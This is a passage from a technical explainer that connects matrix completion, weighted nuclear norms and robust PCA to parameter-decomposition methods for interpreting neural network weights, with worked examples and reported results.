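| Result | Number of entries | For n = 1,000,000 and r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | r(2n − r) | 20 million |
| Minimum for any method (Candès and Tao) | about μ₀ · nr · log n | 138 million |
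| Candès and Recht, for small ranks | C · μ₀ · n^(6/5) · r · log n | 2.2 billion × C |
| Candès and Tao | C · μ² · nr · log⁶ n | 70 trillion × C |
| Recht | 32 · max(μ₁², μ₀) · 2nr · β · log²(2n) | 270 billion for β = 2 |

The number β controls the probability of failure, which is about 1 in 100,000 here. The powers of the logarithm make the bounds large. If the constants were equal, Candès and Tao's bound would be lower than Candès and Recht's only for n above about 10⁵². For a 768 × 768 matrix, Recht's bound is larger than the number of entries even at rank one, so it gives no guarantee for matrices of the size found in VPD's language model. These theorems show how the requirement grows with n and r. In practice the procedure often needs far fewer entries than the bounds require, and it worked well in Candès and Recht's numerical experiments.

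Any method needs enough samples to observe at least one entry in every row. As with the elements of a dictionary, reaching all n rows takes about n log n random samples. If the matrix consists of small blocks along the diagonal, each row must be sampled inside its block, so the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the block size. Candès and Tao used such matrices to show that the minimum number of samples grows in proportion to the coherence.

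To prove that the true matrix M has the smallest nuclear norm among matrices that match the observed entries, these papers construct a second matrix Y, called a dual certificate. Y is zero at every unobserved position, and the nuclear norm of any matrix X is at least that of M plus the inner product of Y with X − M. If X matches the observed entries, X − M is zero at the observed positions and Y is zero at all the others, so their inner product is zero and X cannot have a smaller norm than M. The proofs use the random sampling only to show that such a Y probably exists.

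### Inputs as measurements

Candès and Recht also extend their theorem from single entries to observations of the form fᵀMg, where f and g come from two fixed sets of perpendicular directions. The matrix must be incoherent with respect to those directions. This version is closer to the neural network setting because, if P is one part of a weight matrix and x is an input to it, each entry of Px is an observation of this form with g = x.

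For a mechanism, incoherence would mean that most inputs give a little information about it. Parameter decomposition instead relies on each mechanism mattering on only a few inputs. In the pentagon model with one active feature at a time, each part reads exactly one of the five possible inputs, so its read vector has the maximum coherence of 5. Using each part on few inputs makes the parts separable but also easy to miss, and a very rare mechanism is like the single nonzero entry in a matrix of zeros.

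Suppose a mechanism is needed at one in a million positions in a text, and an analyst examines a million independently chosen positions. The chance of never seeing it in use is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

With 1,000 such mechanisms, the analyst would miss about 368. The expected number missed falls to one after 6.9 million positions and to 0.01 after 11.5 million. The logarithm in the minimum number of observed entries for matrix completion arises for the same reason.

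VPD's training run was much larger. Bushnaq and colleagues report 400,000 steps with 64 texts of 512 tokens each, which comes to about 13 billion positions. A mechanism needed once in a million positions would have come up about 13,000 times, but only once every 31 steps on average. One needed once in ten billion positions would have come up about once, which is probably too rarely to train a subcomponent. Real text is also far from a uniform sample of possible inputs. Matrix completion can partly correct for uneven sampling by weighting the norm, but no weighting can supply information about something that never occurred.

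Inputs can also leave another kind of gap, because their activations may not reach every direction. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) demonstrated this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by running SPD on the pentagon model with an identity matrix in the middle, using inputs in which only one of the five features was ever active. In the matrix that reads the features, the subcomponent for that feature had the right weights for it and arbitrary weights for the other four. Many unused subcomponents also contained nonzero weights for those four features. As with the missing row, nothing ever passed through these weights, so their division among the subcomponents had no effect on the losses. The analyst knows the full matrix, but that fixes only the sum of the subcomponents.

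*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* decomposes GPT-2 small using only two sentences, and the result has the same weakness. The decomposition reproduces the model's outputs on those sentences, but Vigouroux and Sharkey describe it as underdetermined on other inputs.

### Measurements inside the network

An analyst can also measure more on each input. VPD compares only the final outputs of the original and masked networks, but each weight matrix also has its own output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses these outputs in Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). ASPD requires its rank-one parts to reproduce the weight matrix's output on each input. A form of sparse autoencoder, trained at the same time, selects which parts to use. Each part corresponds to one feature in the activations, and the autoencoder switches it on when that feature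 is present.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three language models. The largest, Qwen-3-8B, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as VPD's model. To test the parts found in Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, the rate expected from guessing. VPD improved when they added the local measurements to its training but remained behind ASPD.

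VPD scored no better than guessing, which suggests that its training failed on this matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. ASPD uses extra measurements, but Cao and colleagues left out the losses that test masks, after getting mixed or negative results with them, and do not require the parts to add up to the original weights. Parts can be coherent and reproduce a matrix's outputs without being independently removable. Transcoders are similarly trained to reproduce the outputs of a whole MLP, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation.

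### Random masks and the average case

There are 2^C ways to switch C subcomponents on or off, and partial ablations add more. Of VPD's 9,972 live subcomponents, about 9,767 are unimportant at a typical position and should be removable in any combination, which gives 2^9,767, or about 10^2,940, on-off masks. VPD draws one random mask for each position in each training step, so it tried about 13 billion masks, nearly all of them on different inputs.

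When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they described the idea as checking all combinations "with some probability", and they found that one random mask per step was sufficient. This reasoning is correct in the limiting case where the average error over all masks is exactly zero. The error must then be zero for every mask, because errors can't be negative and the output changes continuously with the mask. In practice the average is small but not zero, so rare masks can still have very large errors.

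Such masks can be very rare. In the earlier example, the small effects of 1,000 subcomponents nearly cancel under random masks, although the worst mask causes an error of 5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the chance that a random mask moves the output upwards by even 2.5 is below e⁻¹²⁵, or about 1 in 10⁵⁴. Testing thirteen billion random masks would almost certainly reveal no sign of the problem. The average share removed from the subcomponents barely changes from one random mask to the next, so additional masks mostly repeat the same test.

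In matrix completion, most sufficiently large random samples of entries are enough to recover a given incoherent matrix. But no sample that leaves out an entry is enough to recover every low-rank matrix, since the missing entry could be the only nonzero one. The restricted isometry property is stronger because it lets the same observations work for all matrices of a given rank. Similarly, random masks test whether a decomposition holds up under most ablations, whereas the removability condition requires it to hold up under all of them.

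A completion theorem gives the exact values of unobserved matrix entries because low rank constrains how the entries relate to one another. A network's outputs under different masks have no comparable constraint in general. If the output on a given input were a linear function of the mask, 9,768 well-chosen masks would determine it for all 2^9,767. If subcomponents also interacted in pairs, about 48 million would be enough. In a network with several nonlinear layers, larger groups can interact as well. In a preliminary study of how subcomponents interact at individual MLP neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of simpler interactions than in the worst case, but they call this far from definitive evidence.

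### Adversarial masks and the worst case

An adversary searches for a harmful mask instead of relying on chance to find one. To evaluate VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues took 128 texts not used in training and adjusted the masks by gradient ascent to make the masked model's predictions differ as much as possible from the original's. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give every next token the same probability.

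| Steps of the adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks on randomly selected matrices gave a divergence of 0.24. After 20 steps of search, the masked model's text still makes some sense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The adversary reached 40, which requires the masked model to give extremely low probabilities to tokens to which the original model gives high probability. It removed only subcomponents that VPD had classified as unimportant, along with the delta components.

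These results also show why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence. Someone who stopped after 20 steps would have had no sign of what the adversary finds after 160. In matrix completion, a dual certificate proves that no better solution exists for the matrix at hand. VPD has no equivalent, so failing to find a harmful mask does not prove that none exists.

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness mainly to combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the model's output on one input and another set explains it on a second. If unimportant components can be removed in any combination, the two sets together must work on both inputs. An analyst can then join explanations of single inputs into explanations of broader behaviour, such as closing brackets.

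They nevertheless argue that complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary with full freedom could add up the interference from superposition and so reject decompositions that most people would consider correct. They suggest a practical standard based on the ablations someone might really want to make. For example, an engineer who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology removes the same subcomponents on every input. That choice is unlikely to be exactly tuned to the interference on some unrelated text, and if it were, the damage would be limited to that text. The adversary in the evaluation therefore has to use the same masks for all 128 texts.

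This argument justifies some lack of robustness but probably not all of it. A mask that ruins predictions across 128 texts isn't tuned to any single text, so by the researchers' own reasoning it is evidence of systematic flaws. A search over tens of thousands of subcomponents might still exploit interference that these texts share. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they suspect that substantially more is achievable.

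Part of the strictness also comes from testing subcomponents one by one. If two subcomponents form a single rank-two component, like the two halves of a rotation, only masks that scale both equally are relevant, but VPD's adversary can scale them separately. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so training can't take the groups into account.

### Targeted decomposition

Since nobody can test every input and mask, an analyst may prefer to explain a narrower range of inputs. Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), the method that Vigouroux and Sharkey propose, does this without the arbitrary weights that result from training on a few inputs alone. The analyst chooses the target data, and tPD alternates between these and ordinary text from the model's training distribution:

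- **On target data**, a few rank-one subcomponents must reproduce the output. An adversary chooses the masks and can remove any share of the delta component, so the subcomponents cannot depend on it.
- **On other data**, the delta component always stays in place, and only the subcomponents receive random masks.

The importance penalty applies to both kinds of data but not to the delta component. A mechanism that the model never uses on the target data can therefore move into the delta component without being penalized. The penalty also discourages the subcomponents from being active on other text unless the model needs them there. In VPD the delta component is supposed to be unnecessary everywhere, whereas in tPD it holds everything the analyst has chosen not to explain.

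Vigouroux and Sharkey first targeted three inputs of the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. They recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms in the matrix that leads into the neurons. As few as five subcomponents per matrix were enough, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition, and training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

They then returned to VPD's language model and targeted CSS, the code that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972, with about 90 in use at a typical position. When they ran the model with only these subcomponents, its divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language. On English text, this reduced model mostly predicted "the". Some subcomponents were very specific, such as one for indentation in CSS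 that was inactive on indentation in Python. Removing such subcomponents made predictions worse on CSS and left those on other languages almost unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a stricter test on a 12-layer model with two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". They found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one prompt erased its completion with almost no effect on other text. When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without other text or the delta component, every subcomponent they removed had large side effects. They also swapped the write vectors within two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The swap is better evidence than the removals because training does not reward subcomponents for working after such a change. However,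 they acknowledge that memorised phrases like these are easy targets.

On VPD's four-layer model, the same two prompts gave 77 subcomponents, 69 of which closely matched a subcomponent from a run on one of the prompts alone. Two runs with different random seeds also agreed well, especially on the read vectors. But the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on these prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. If two subcomponents of the same matrix always act together with constant strengths on the target data, a single rank-one matrix can replace both. The runs may therefore agree so well partly because two prompts require so few distinctions.

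Narrow target data can also reveal only part of a mechanism. In the pentagon model with the identity matrix, targeting one feature recovered a rank-one part of the identity, and targeting three features recovered all of it. The target data must vary enough to separate the mechanisms of interest and exercise each one fully.

Redundant mechanisms are harder to detect. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which was sufficient, and tPD missed many of the duplicated parts. More masks would not have helped, because if tPD gives one copy an importance of 1, that copy stays intact under every permitted mask, and removing the other never changes the output. To look for hidden duplicates, they removed subcomponents that tPD had classified as important. If this damaged the network reduced to its active subcomponents much more than it damaged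 the original, the original probably contained a backup. By this test, the numpy and pandas decomposition seemed complete, but the CSS decomposition appeared to have missed some redundant mechanisms.

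## Weighted norms and what they should weight

The nuclear norm weights all singular values equally, and the basic completion theorems assume that every entry is equally likely to be observed. Researchers have relaxed both by adding weights, so the term "weighted norm" covers several unrelated techniques. The weights may apply to the singular values or to the rows, columns or entries of the matrix, or they may come from a network's activations or its loss. Each choice reflects a different assumption about what matters, and some of these assumptions suit mechanisms much better than others.

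### Weights on singular values

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Weighted Nuclear Norm Minimization with Application to Image Denoising*, replaced the nuclear norm with the sum of wᵢσᵢ, where σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value and wᵢ is a non-negative weight. Small weights on the large singular values reduce the shrinkage that the plain norm causes. With the same error term as in soft-thresholding, the aim is to minimise

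½ ‖X − Y‖² + Σ wᵢ σᵢ(X).

If the weights increase as the singular values decrease, the solution soft-thresholds each singular value by its own weight, wᵢ. Gu and colleagues leave out the factor ½, so their thresholds are wᵢ/2. They make each weight inversely proportional to the singular value, wᵢ = C/σᵢ.

In the example with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, C = 5.59 gives weights of 0.83 and 2.5. The smaller singular value disappears, as it did under the plain nuclear norm, but the larger one loses 12% instead of 37%.

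Ideally the weights would depend on the singular values of the true matrix, but these are unknown. One can approximate the weights by repeatedly recomputing them from the shrunken values and thresholding Y again. Gu, Xie and colleagues derived the limit of this process in *Weighted Nuclear Norm Minimization and Its Applications to Low Level Vision*. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a singular value σ of Y becomes (σ + √(σ² − 4C))/2, or zero if σ is below 2√C. Large values change little, but medium ones can shrink to zero. With C = 5.59, a singular value of 4 falls to 2.60, then 1.85, then 0.98 and finally 0.

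Xie, Gu and colleagues (2015), in *Weighted Schatten p-Norm Minimization for Image Denoising and Background Subtraction*, combined the weights with a Schatten-p penalty, which gives Σ wᵢσᵢᵖ. For p = ½, every singular value below 1.5 · wᵢ^(2/3) becomes zero, and the larger a surviving value is, the less it shrinks. Here are the results for the example:

| Penalty | Weights | Larger singular value (6.71) | Smaller singular value (2.24) |
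|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 2.5 and 2.5 | 4.21 | 0 |
| Weighted nuclear norm | 0.83 and 2.5 | 5.87 | 0 |
| Weighted nuclear norm, weights recomputed | C = 5.59 | 5.73 | 0 |
| Schatten, p = ½ | 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.21 | 0 |
| Weighted Schatten, p = ½ | 0.83 and 2.5 | 6.55 | 0 |

A penalty with growing weights is not convex. With weights 0 and 1, for example, the diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a penalty of 0, but their average, the identity, has a penalty of 1. The thresholding formula still gives the global optimum, as *On the Optimal Solution of Weighted Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2014) showed for the weighted nuclear norm and Xie and colleagues showed for its Schatten version. The formula works because thresholding keeps the singular values in descending order, so each weight still applies to its intended value.

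Weights in the opposite order make the penalty convex, but then thresholding each value separately can fail. Suppose the singular values are 3 and 2.8, with weights 2 and 0.5. Thresholding gives 1 and 2.3, which reverses their order, so the larger weight is no longer on the larger value. The correct answer is 1.65 for both. Gu and colleagues' 2014 paper wrongly gives the simple thresholding formula for this case too. Their later paper shows that, for weights in any order, the optimum is the solution of a quadratic programme, a standard convex problem, with the order of the singular values as a constraint.

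### Large singular values as signal

Small weights on large singular values make sense if those values are mostly signal, as is likely in image denoising. Gu and colleagues collect many similar patches from one image and make each patch a column of a matrix. What the patches have in common produces a few large singular values, while random noise spreads over all directions. On 20 test images with heavy noise, the weighted norm gave an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.75 decibels, compared with 25.05 for the plain nuclear norm and 26.41 for BM3D, a standard denoising method.

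The weights also help with matrix completion. Gu and colleagues removed 20% of the entries from random 400 × 400 matrices of rank 160. The relative error was 0.085 with the plain norm and less than 0.000001 with the weighted norm. These matrices are ideal for the method because their singular values are either large or exactly zero. Whole photographs are less suitable because they have many small singular values, which Gu and colleagues warn contain a lot of the detail, so the method is applied to groups of similar patches instead.

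A trained weight matrix has no comparable noise, since the analyst knows every entry exactly. The size of its singular values is also partly arbitrary. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by reciprocal positive factors preserves the network's function but changes the singular values of both matrices. A mechanism with small weights may act on large activations, or later layers may amplify its output. It may also be essential on a few inputs and have no effect on the rest. Weighting the norm inversely to the singular values would shrink such a mechanism most, and recomputing the norm's weights could remove it entirely.

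*Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* argues informally that, for a single component, its normalised simplicity penalty should be almost the same as the penalty of Xie and colleagues. The two are only loosely similar, because normalisation divides all the singular values of a component by the same number, whereas Xie and colleagues give each singular value its own weight. The normalised penalty therefore doesn't rest on the assumption that a component with small weights is unimportant.

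### Weights for uneven sampling

In matrix completion, weights can also correct for uneven sampling. On Netflix, some users had rated over 10,000 films and others fewer than five. Salakhutdinov and Srebro showed in *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World* (2010) that uneven sampling can seriously harm completion with the nuclear norm, which they call the trace norm.

In one simulation, half of the observations came from a 300 × 300 block and half from a 4,700 × 4,700 block, with no rows or columns in common. Both blocks had rank two and entries of about the same size. The nuclear norm of such a block grows with its width, so it was about 424 for the small block and 6,647 for the large one. A limit on the norm loose enough to fit the large block lets the procedure fit noise in the small block, and a stricter limit prevents it from fitting the large block. In the worst case, completing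 an n × n matrix takes about n^(4/3) observations instead of roughly n, which is a hundred times as many when n = 1,000,000.

Salakhutdinov and Srebro corrected this by multiplying each row by the square root of the probability that an observation falls in it, and each column likewise, before taking the nuclear norm. In the simulation, this weighting divides the small block's norm by 600 and the large block's by 9,400, so both equal 0.71. The lowest achievable error fell from 0.50 to 0.43. On the Netflix data, the typical error in predicting a rating fell from 0.924 to 0.911 stars, and slightly weaker weights reduced it to 0.909.

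The correction penalises frequent users more than rare ones, although a regulariser normally matters less as data accumulate. Errors on frequent users also count more often, so the weights keep the penalty in proportion to the errors. Similarly, in SPD and VPD, a subcomponent needed at one position in a million adds very little to the average importance penalty, but leaving it out also adds very little to the average error.

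*Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* (Foygel, Shamir and colleagues, 2011) shows that the weights can fail when rows and columns are not sampled independently. Suppose there are s observations, the top left entry has a probability of 1/s, and no other entry in its row or column is ever sampled. An entry of size s there would contribute only s × √(1/s) × √(1/s) = 1 to the weighted norm. The sample misses this entry about 37% of the time, and the procedure may then fill it with an enormous wrong value.

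Foygel and colleagues fixed this by averaging the row and column frequencies with uniform ones, so that no weight comes close to zero. They proved that, for any sampling distribution, the expected error then exceeds the best achievable within the class by at most a constant times √(rn log n / s), where r sets the limit on the norm. On the Netflix data, giving the uniform frequencies a 10% share reduced the error only from 0.911 to 0.910.

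The analyst of a network does not need sampling weights, because no entries of W are missing. But the failure that Foygel and colleagues found has a counterpart in the arbitrary weights that Vigouroux and Sharkey found for features missing from the data. A data-weighted objective barely constrains the solution in directions to which the data give almost no weight.

### Weights on single entries

A weighted norm can give every entry its own weight, according to how much that parameter matters. For a matrix M and weights hᵢⱼ, the task is then to find a low-rank X that minimises Σ hᵢⱼ(Mᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)². Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, proved that this is NP-hard even for rank one, and even if a very close approximation to the optimum would do. When the weights are equal, the SVD solves the problem and every local minimum is global,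 but Gillis and Glineur found four local minima in a 3 × 3 example with unequal weights.

If some weights are zero, there may be no best solution at all. Here the top right entry of the first matrix has no weight, and the second matrix has rank one:

```
[1  ?]     [1  1/ε]
[0  1]     [ε   1 ]
```

No rank-one matrix fits all three known entries exactly, but as ε shrinks, the second matrix fits them ever more closely while its remaining entry grows without limit.

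The problem is easy again if each weight is the product of a row weight and a column weight, hᵢⱼ = sᵢtⱼ. The solution is to multiply the rows of M by √sᵢ and its columns by √tⱼ, truncate the SVD of the result, and undo the scaling. The same approach works when full invertible matrices multiply M on the left and right, which allows the weights to come from data.

### Weights from activations

A layer's weights matter only through the outputs they produce. Instead of approximating W entry by entry, we can therefore look for the rank-R matrix X whose outputs Xx are closest to Wx on real activations x. Let A be the average of xxᵀ over the data, which is the covariance matrix of the activations without the mean subtracted. The average squared error is then

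E ‖Wx − Xx‖² = ‖(W − X)A^½‖²,

where A^½ is the symmetric square root of A. If A is invertible, XA^½ has the same rank as X. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice for XA^½ is the truncated SVD of WA^½. Undoing the weighting gives

X = [WA^½]_R A^(−½) = U_R U_Rᵀ W,

where [·]_R means keeping the R largest singular values, and the columns of U_R are the first R left singular vectors of WA^½. These are the perpendicular directions in which the outputs Wx are strongest on average. The approximation therefore keeps those output directions and discards the rest.

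For example, suppose the input to the 2 × 2 matrix from before is (1, 0) 90% of the time and (0, 1) otherwise. The best rank-one approximations with and without the data are quite different:

```
   W          plain SVD      activation-weighted
[3  0]       [1.5  1.5]        [2.79  2.32]
[4  5]       [4.5  4.5]        [4.14  3.44]
```

The plain approximation has a squared error of 2.5 on either input. The weighted approximation has an average squared error of 0.84, with 0.07 on the common input and 7.8 on the rare one. This trade is good for an engineer who wants to compress the layer but bad for someone looking for mechanisms, because the weighted approximation captures very little of the part of the layer that handles the rare input.

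### Weights from loss curvature

Activations alone don't show whether later layers use an output. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, included this by weighting directions according to the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. They estimate it with a method called K-FAC from two matrices: A, as defined above, and G, the average outer product of the loss gradients at the layer's output. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G, and vⱼ and μⱼ those of A. Near a minimum, changing W by a small matrix D raises the average loss by about

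½ Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢᵀ D vⱼ)².

If all the λᵢ are 1, this is half the activation-weighted error for the same change.

The eigenvectors split W into rank-one pieces, one for each pair of directions uᵢ and vⱼ, each with curvature λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues keep the highest-curvature pieces needed to reach a chosen share of the total curvature and delete the rest. If the eigenvalues were 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four curvatures would be 12, 4, 3 and 1, and keeping 60% of the total would leave only the first piece. This choice does not depend on how much of W lies in each piece.

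They expected the deleted pieces to contain memorised text. A single memorised passage has high curvature, because small changes to certain weights destroy it, but other passages depend on other directions. A direction with curvature 100 on one text in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average, while a direction with curvature 1 on every text adds 1. Memorisation therefore has lower curvature than shared mechanisms when averaged over the data. Activations in one layer of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, supported this. Memorised text activated the lower-curvature half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the highest-curvature tenth 26% more strongly.

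Merullo and colleagues then edited two MLP matrices in each of three layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. To measure memorisation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested the model on famous quotations. For comparison, they removed small singular values with the plain SVD and tried Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

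| Edit | Training passages recalled | Quotations recalled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit removed far more of the quotations than Balanced Subnet, which was not trained on them. Plain SVD did about as well as the curvature edit without using activations or gradients, although the researchers chose its layers and settings separately. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in two other models. In the 1B version of OLMo-2, recall of quotations fell to 28% with the curvature edit and 40% with the SVD. In an image classifier trained with some wrong labels, both edits cut recall of the wrong labels from 82% to 3.5%. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the correct label for 67% of those images, compared with 59% after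 the SVD. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67% to 72%. The researchers used memorised examples to decide which layers to edit, so the method still depends partly on such data.

The effects on the 7B model's other abilities are more informative about mechanisms. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the answer in the prompt. It kept 74–86% on questions that required stored facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reasoned exactly like the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Factual accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, while knowledge of countries' largest cities barely changed.

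Parameter decomposition should isolate the recall of a rare fact, since only a few inputs need it. But when curvature is averaged over the data, this recall falls in the same low range as memorised passages and directions that do nothing. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions may contain precise and sophisticated structure. Their method separates broad kinds of ability, and they do not claim that any single piece is a mechanism.

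### One weighting gives one basis

Weightings derived from data are the most relevant to finding mechanisms, because they depend on what the network does with W. But a single weighting still produces a single basis, which is perpendicular under that weighting. In the 2 × 2 example, the column parts write in the directions (3, 4) and (0, 5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The activation-weighted SVD always returns perpendicular write vectors, so it cannot find these parts, however often each input occurs. It could find two mechanisms with perpendicular write vectors if their read strengths V·x were uncorrelated across inputs.

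Weighting the outputs as well gives enough freedom to make any set of linearly independent parts perpendicular. But choosing the right pair of weightings requires already knowing the parts, and there is no reason to expect the average activations and gradients to supply that pair.

Even the ideal weighting would fail with superposition, because a basis of a plane has only two directions, too few for the pentagon's five features. K-FAC would split the model's second matrix, Wᵀ, into as many as ten rank-one pieces, but each would read one of the same two perpendicular directions, and at most one of those directions could match a feature.

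Averaging also discards the information that identifies sparsely used parts. Suppose the layer is the 2 × 2 identity, and its inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Each input needs only one of the two parts along the coordinate axes. If the inputs are instead (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each needs only one of the two diagonal parts. The right decomposition is different, but A is half the identity matrix in both cases, so no method that uses the activations only through A can distinguish them.

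Several weightings from different kinds of text could do better. Suppose the activations are sums of n independent directions, the columns of an invertible matrix M, whose strengths are uncorrelated within each kind of text but vary in size between them. Two kinds of text then give A₁ = MD₁Mᵀ and A₂ = MD₂Mᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal, and

A₁A₂⁻¹ = M D₁D₂⁻¹ M⁻¹.

This is the same simultaneous diagonalisation used to separate the parts of a tensor. It recovers the columns of M even if they overlap, as long as the ratios in D₁D₂⁻¹ all differ. If there are more directions than dimensions, M is not invertible, and the analyst would need more kinds of text and a different algorithm. SPD and VPD learn a separate set of importances for every input.

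## Robust PCA and the separation of low-rank from sparse parts

Parameter decomposition starts with a complete matrix and looks for the parts that add up to it. A closely related problem in recovery theory is robust principal component analysis (robust PCA). Here someone knows a matrix M and wants to split it into a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S, meaning one with few nonzero entries:

M = L + S.

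Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) truncates the SVD of a data matrix, and one badly wrong entry can throw the result off by any amount. Robust PCA separates such entries, however large, into a sparse matrix S, leaving a low-rank matrix L. Sometimes S is the part of interest, as when separating moving people from the background of a video. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) used 200 frames from an airport camera as the columns of a matrix with 25,344 rows, one for each pixel. L captured the background, which hardly changes, and S captured people walking past, who cover few pixels. One person who stood still throughout the video ended up in L because the method uses only the structure of the matrix, and a motionless person is as constant across frames as the background.

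### The convex programme and its guarantee

Finding the split directly is NP-hard in general. The convex substitute is to minimise

‖L‖₊ + λ Σ |Sᵢⱼ|

over all pairs that add up to M, where ‖L‖₊ stands for the nuclear norm of L. The sum of absolute values replaces the number of nonzero entries, just as the nuclear norm replaces the rank, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Candès and colleagues proved that for n × n matrices, λ = 1/√n gives exactly the true L and S, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰ for some constant c, under three conditions:

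- L is incoherent, with coherence at most μ. The matrix UVᵀ built from its singular vectors also has no entry larger than √(μr)/n, where r is the rank of L.
- The rank of L is at most a constant times n/(μ log² n).
- S has at most a constant share of nonzero entries, at uniformly random positions. Their sizes and signs do not matter.

An example with n = 100, and so λ = 0.1, shows why this choice of λ is reasonable. Each matrix below has ones in the stated places and zeros elsewhere.

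| Ones in | Cost as part of L | Cost as part of S |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 100 | 1,000 |
| One entry | 1 | 0.1 |
| One full row | 10 | 10 |

The full matrix adds less to the objective when it is placed in L, and the single entry adds less when it is placed in S, as they should. The full row adds the same amount in either.

For a 768 × 768 matrix with the lowest possible coherence, the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a rank of about 17 times an unspecified constant. Simulations were more encouraging. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 50 with 100,000 wrong entries, the programme found the correct rank and the correct number of nonzero entries in the sparse part. When the locations of the wrong entries were known, the task became matrix completion, which succeeded over a much wider range of ranks.

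### Directions that do not overlap

The split into L and S is not unique if some small change N can be added to L without raising its rank and subtracted from S without making any of its zeros nonzero. In that case, L + N and S − N are another valid split.

Let L be a 3 × 3 matrix of ones. To first order, the changes that keep its rank at one add some number to each row and some number to each column. In any such change, the top left and center entries have the same sum as the top middle and middle left entries, so the top left entry cannot be the only nonzero one. If S is nonzero only in that corner, no nonzero change preserves both the rank of L and the zeros of S. But if S fills the first row, adding the same number to every entry of that row preserves both, and no method can determine how much of the row belongs to L.

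Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, showed that for an analyst who knew the possible changes to L and to S in advance, the split would be unique exactly when the two sets share only the zero matrix. They then derived a condition for analysts without this knowledge, using two quantities:

- ξ is the largest entry in any possible change to L whose largest singular value is at most 1. A small ξ means that these changes always spread over many entries.
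- η is the largest singular value of any possible change to S whose entries are at most 1 in size. A small η means that changes to S never line up into a strong low-rank pattern.

If ξη is below 1, the sets share only the zero matrix. If ξη is below 1/6, the convex programme recovers the true low-rank and sparse parts for a suitable range of λ. Unlike the theorem of Candès and colleagues, this result involves no randomness.

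A version that is easier to check uses d, the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of S, and β, the length of the longest projection of a unit coordinate vector onto the row or column space of L. The programme succeeds if dβ is below 1/12. Since β is at least √(r/n), a 768 × 768 matrix with L of rank one can meet this condition only if S has at most two nonzero entries in each row and column. If L has rank six or more, S can have none. Candès and colleagues can allow a fixed share of all entries to be nonzero because they assume the positions are random, but there is no reason to expect random positions in a trained network.

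### An alternating algorithm on a small matrix

Here is a matrix that ordinary PCA handles badly:

```
[6  1  1]     [1  1  1]     [5  0  0]
[1  1  1]  =  [1  1  1]  +  [0  0  0]
[1  1  1]     [1  1  1]     [0  0  0]
```

The closest rank-one matrix mostly reproduces the top left entry, with 5.86 there, 1.32 in the rest of the first row and column, and 0.30 elsewhere.

Lin, Chen and Ma (2010), in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*, solve the convex programme by updating L and S in turn. They also keep a running total Z of the amount by which L + S has missed M. Each round has three steps, where t is a fixed number:

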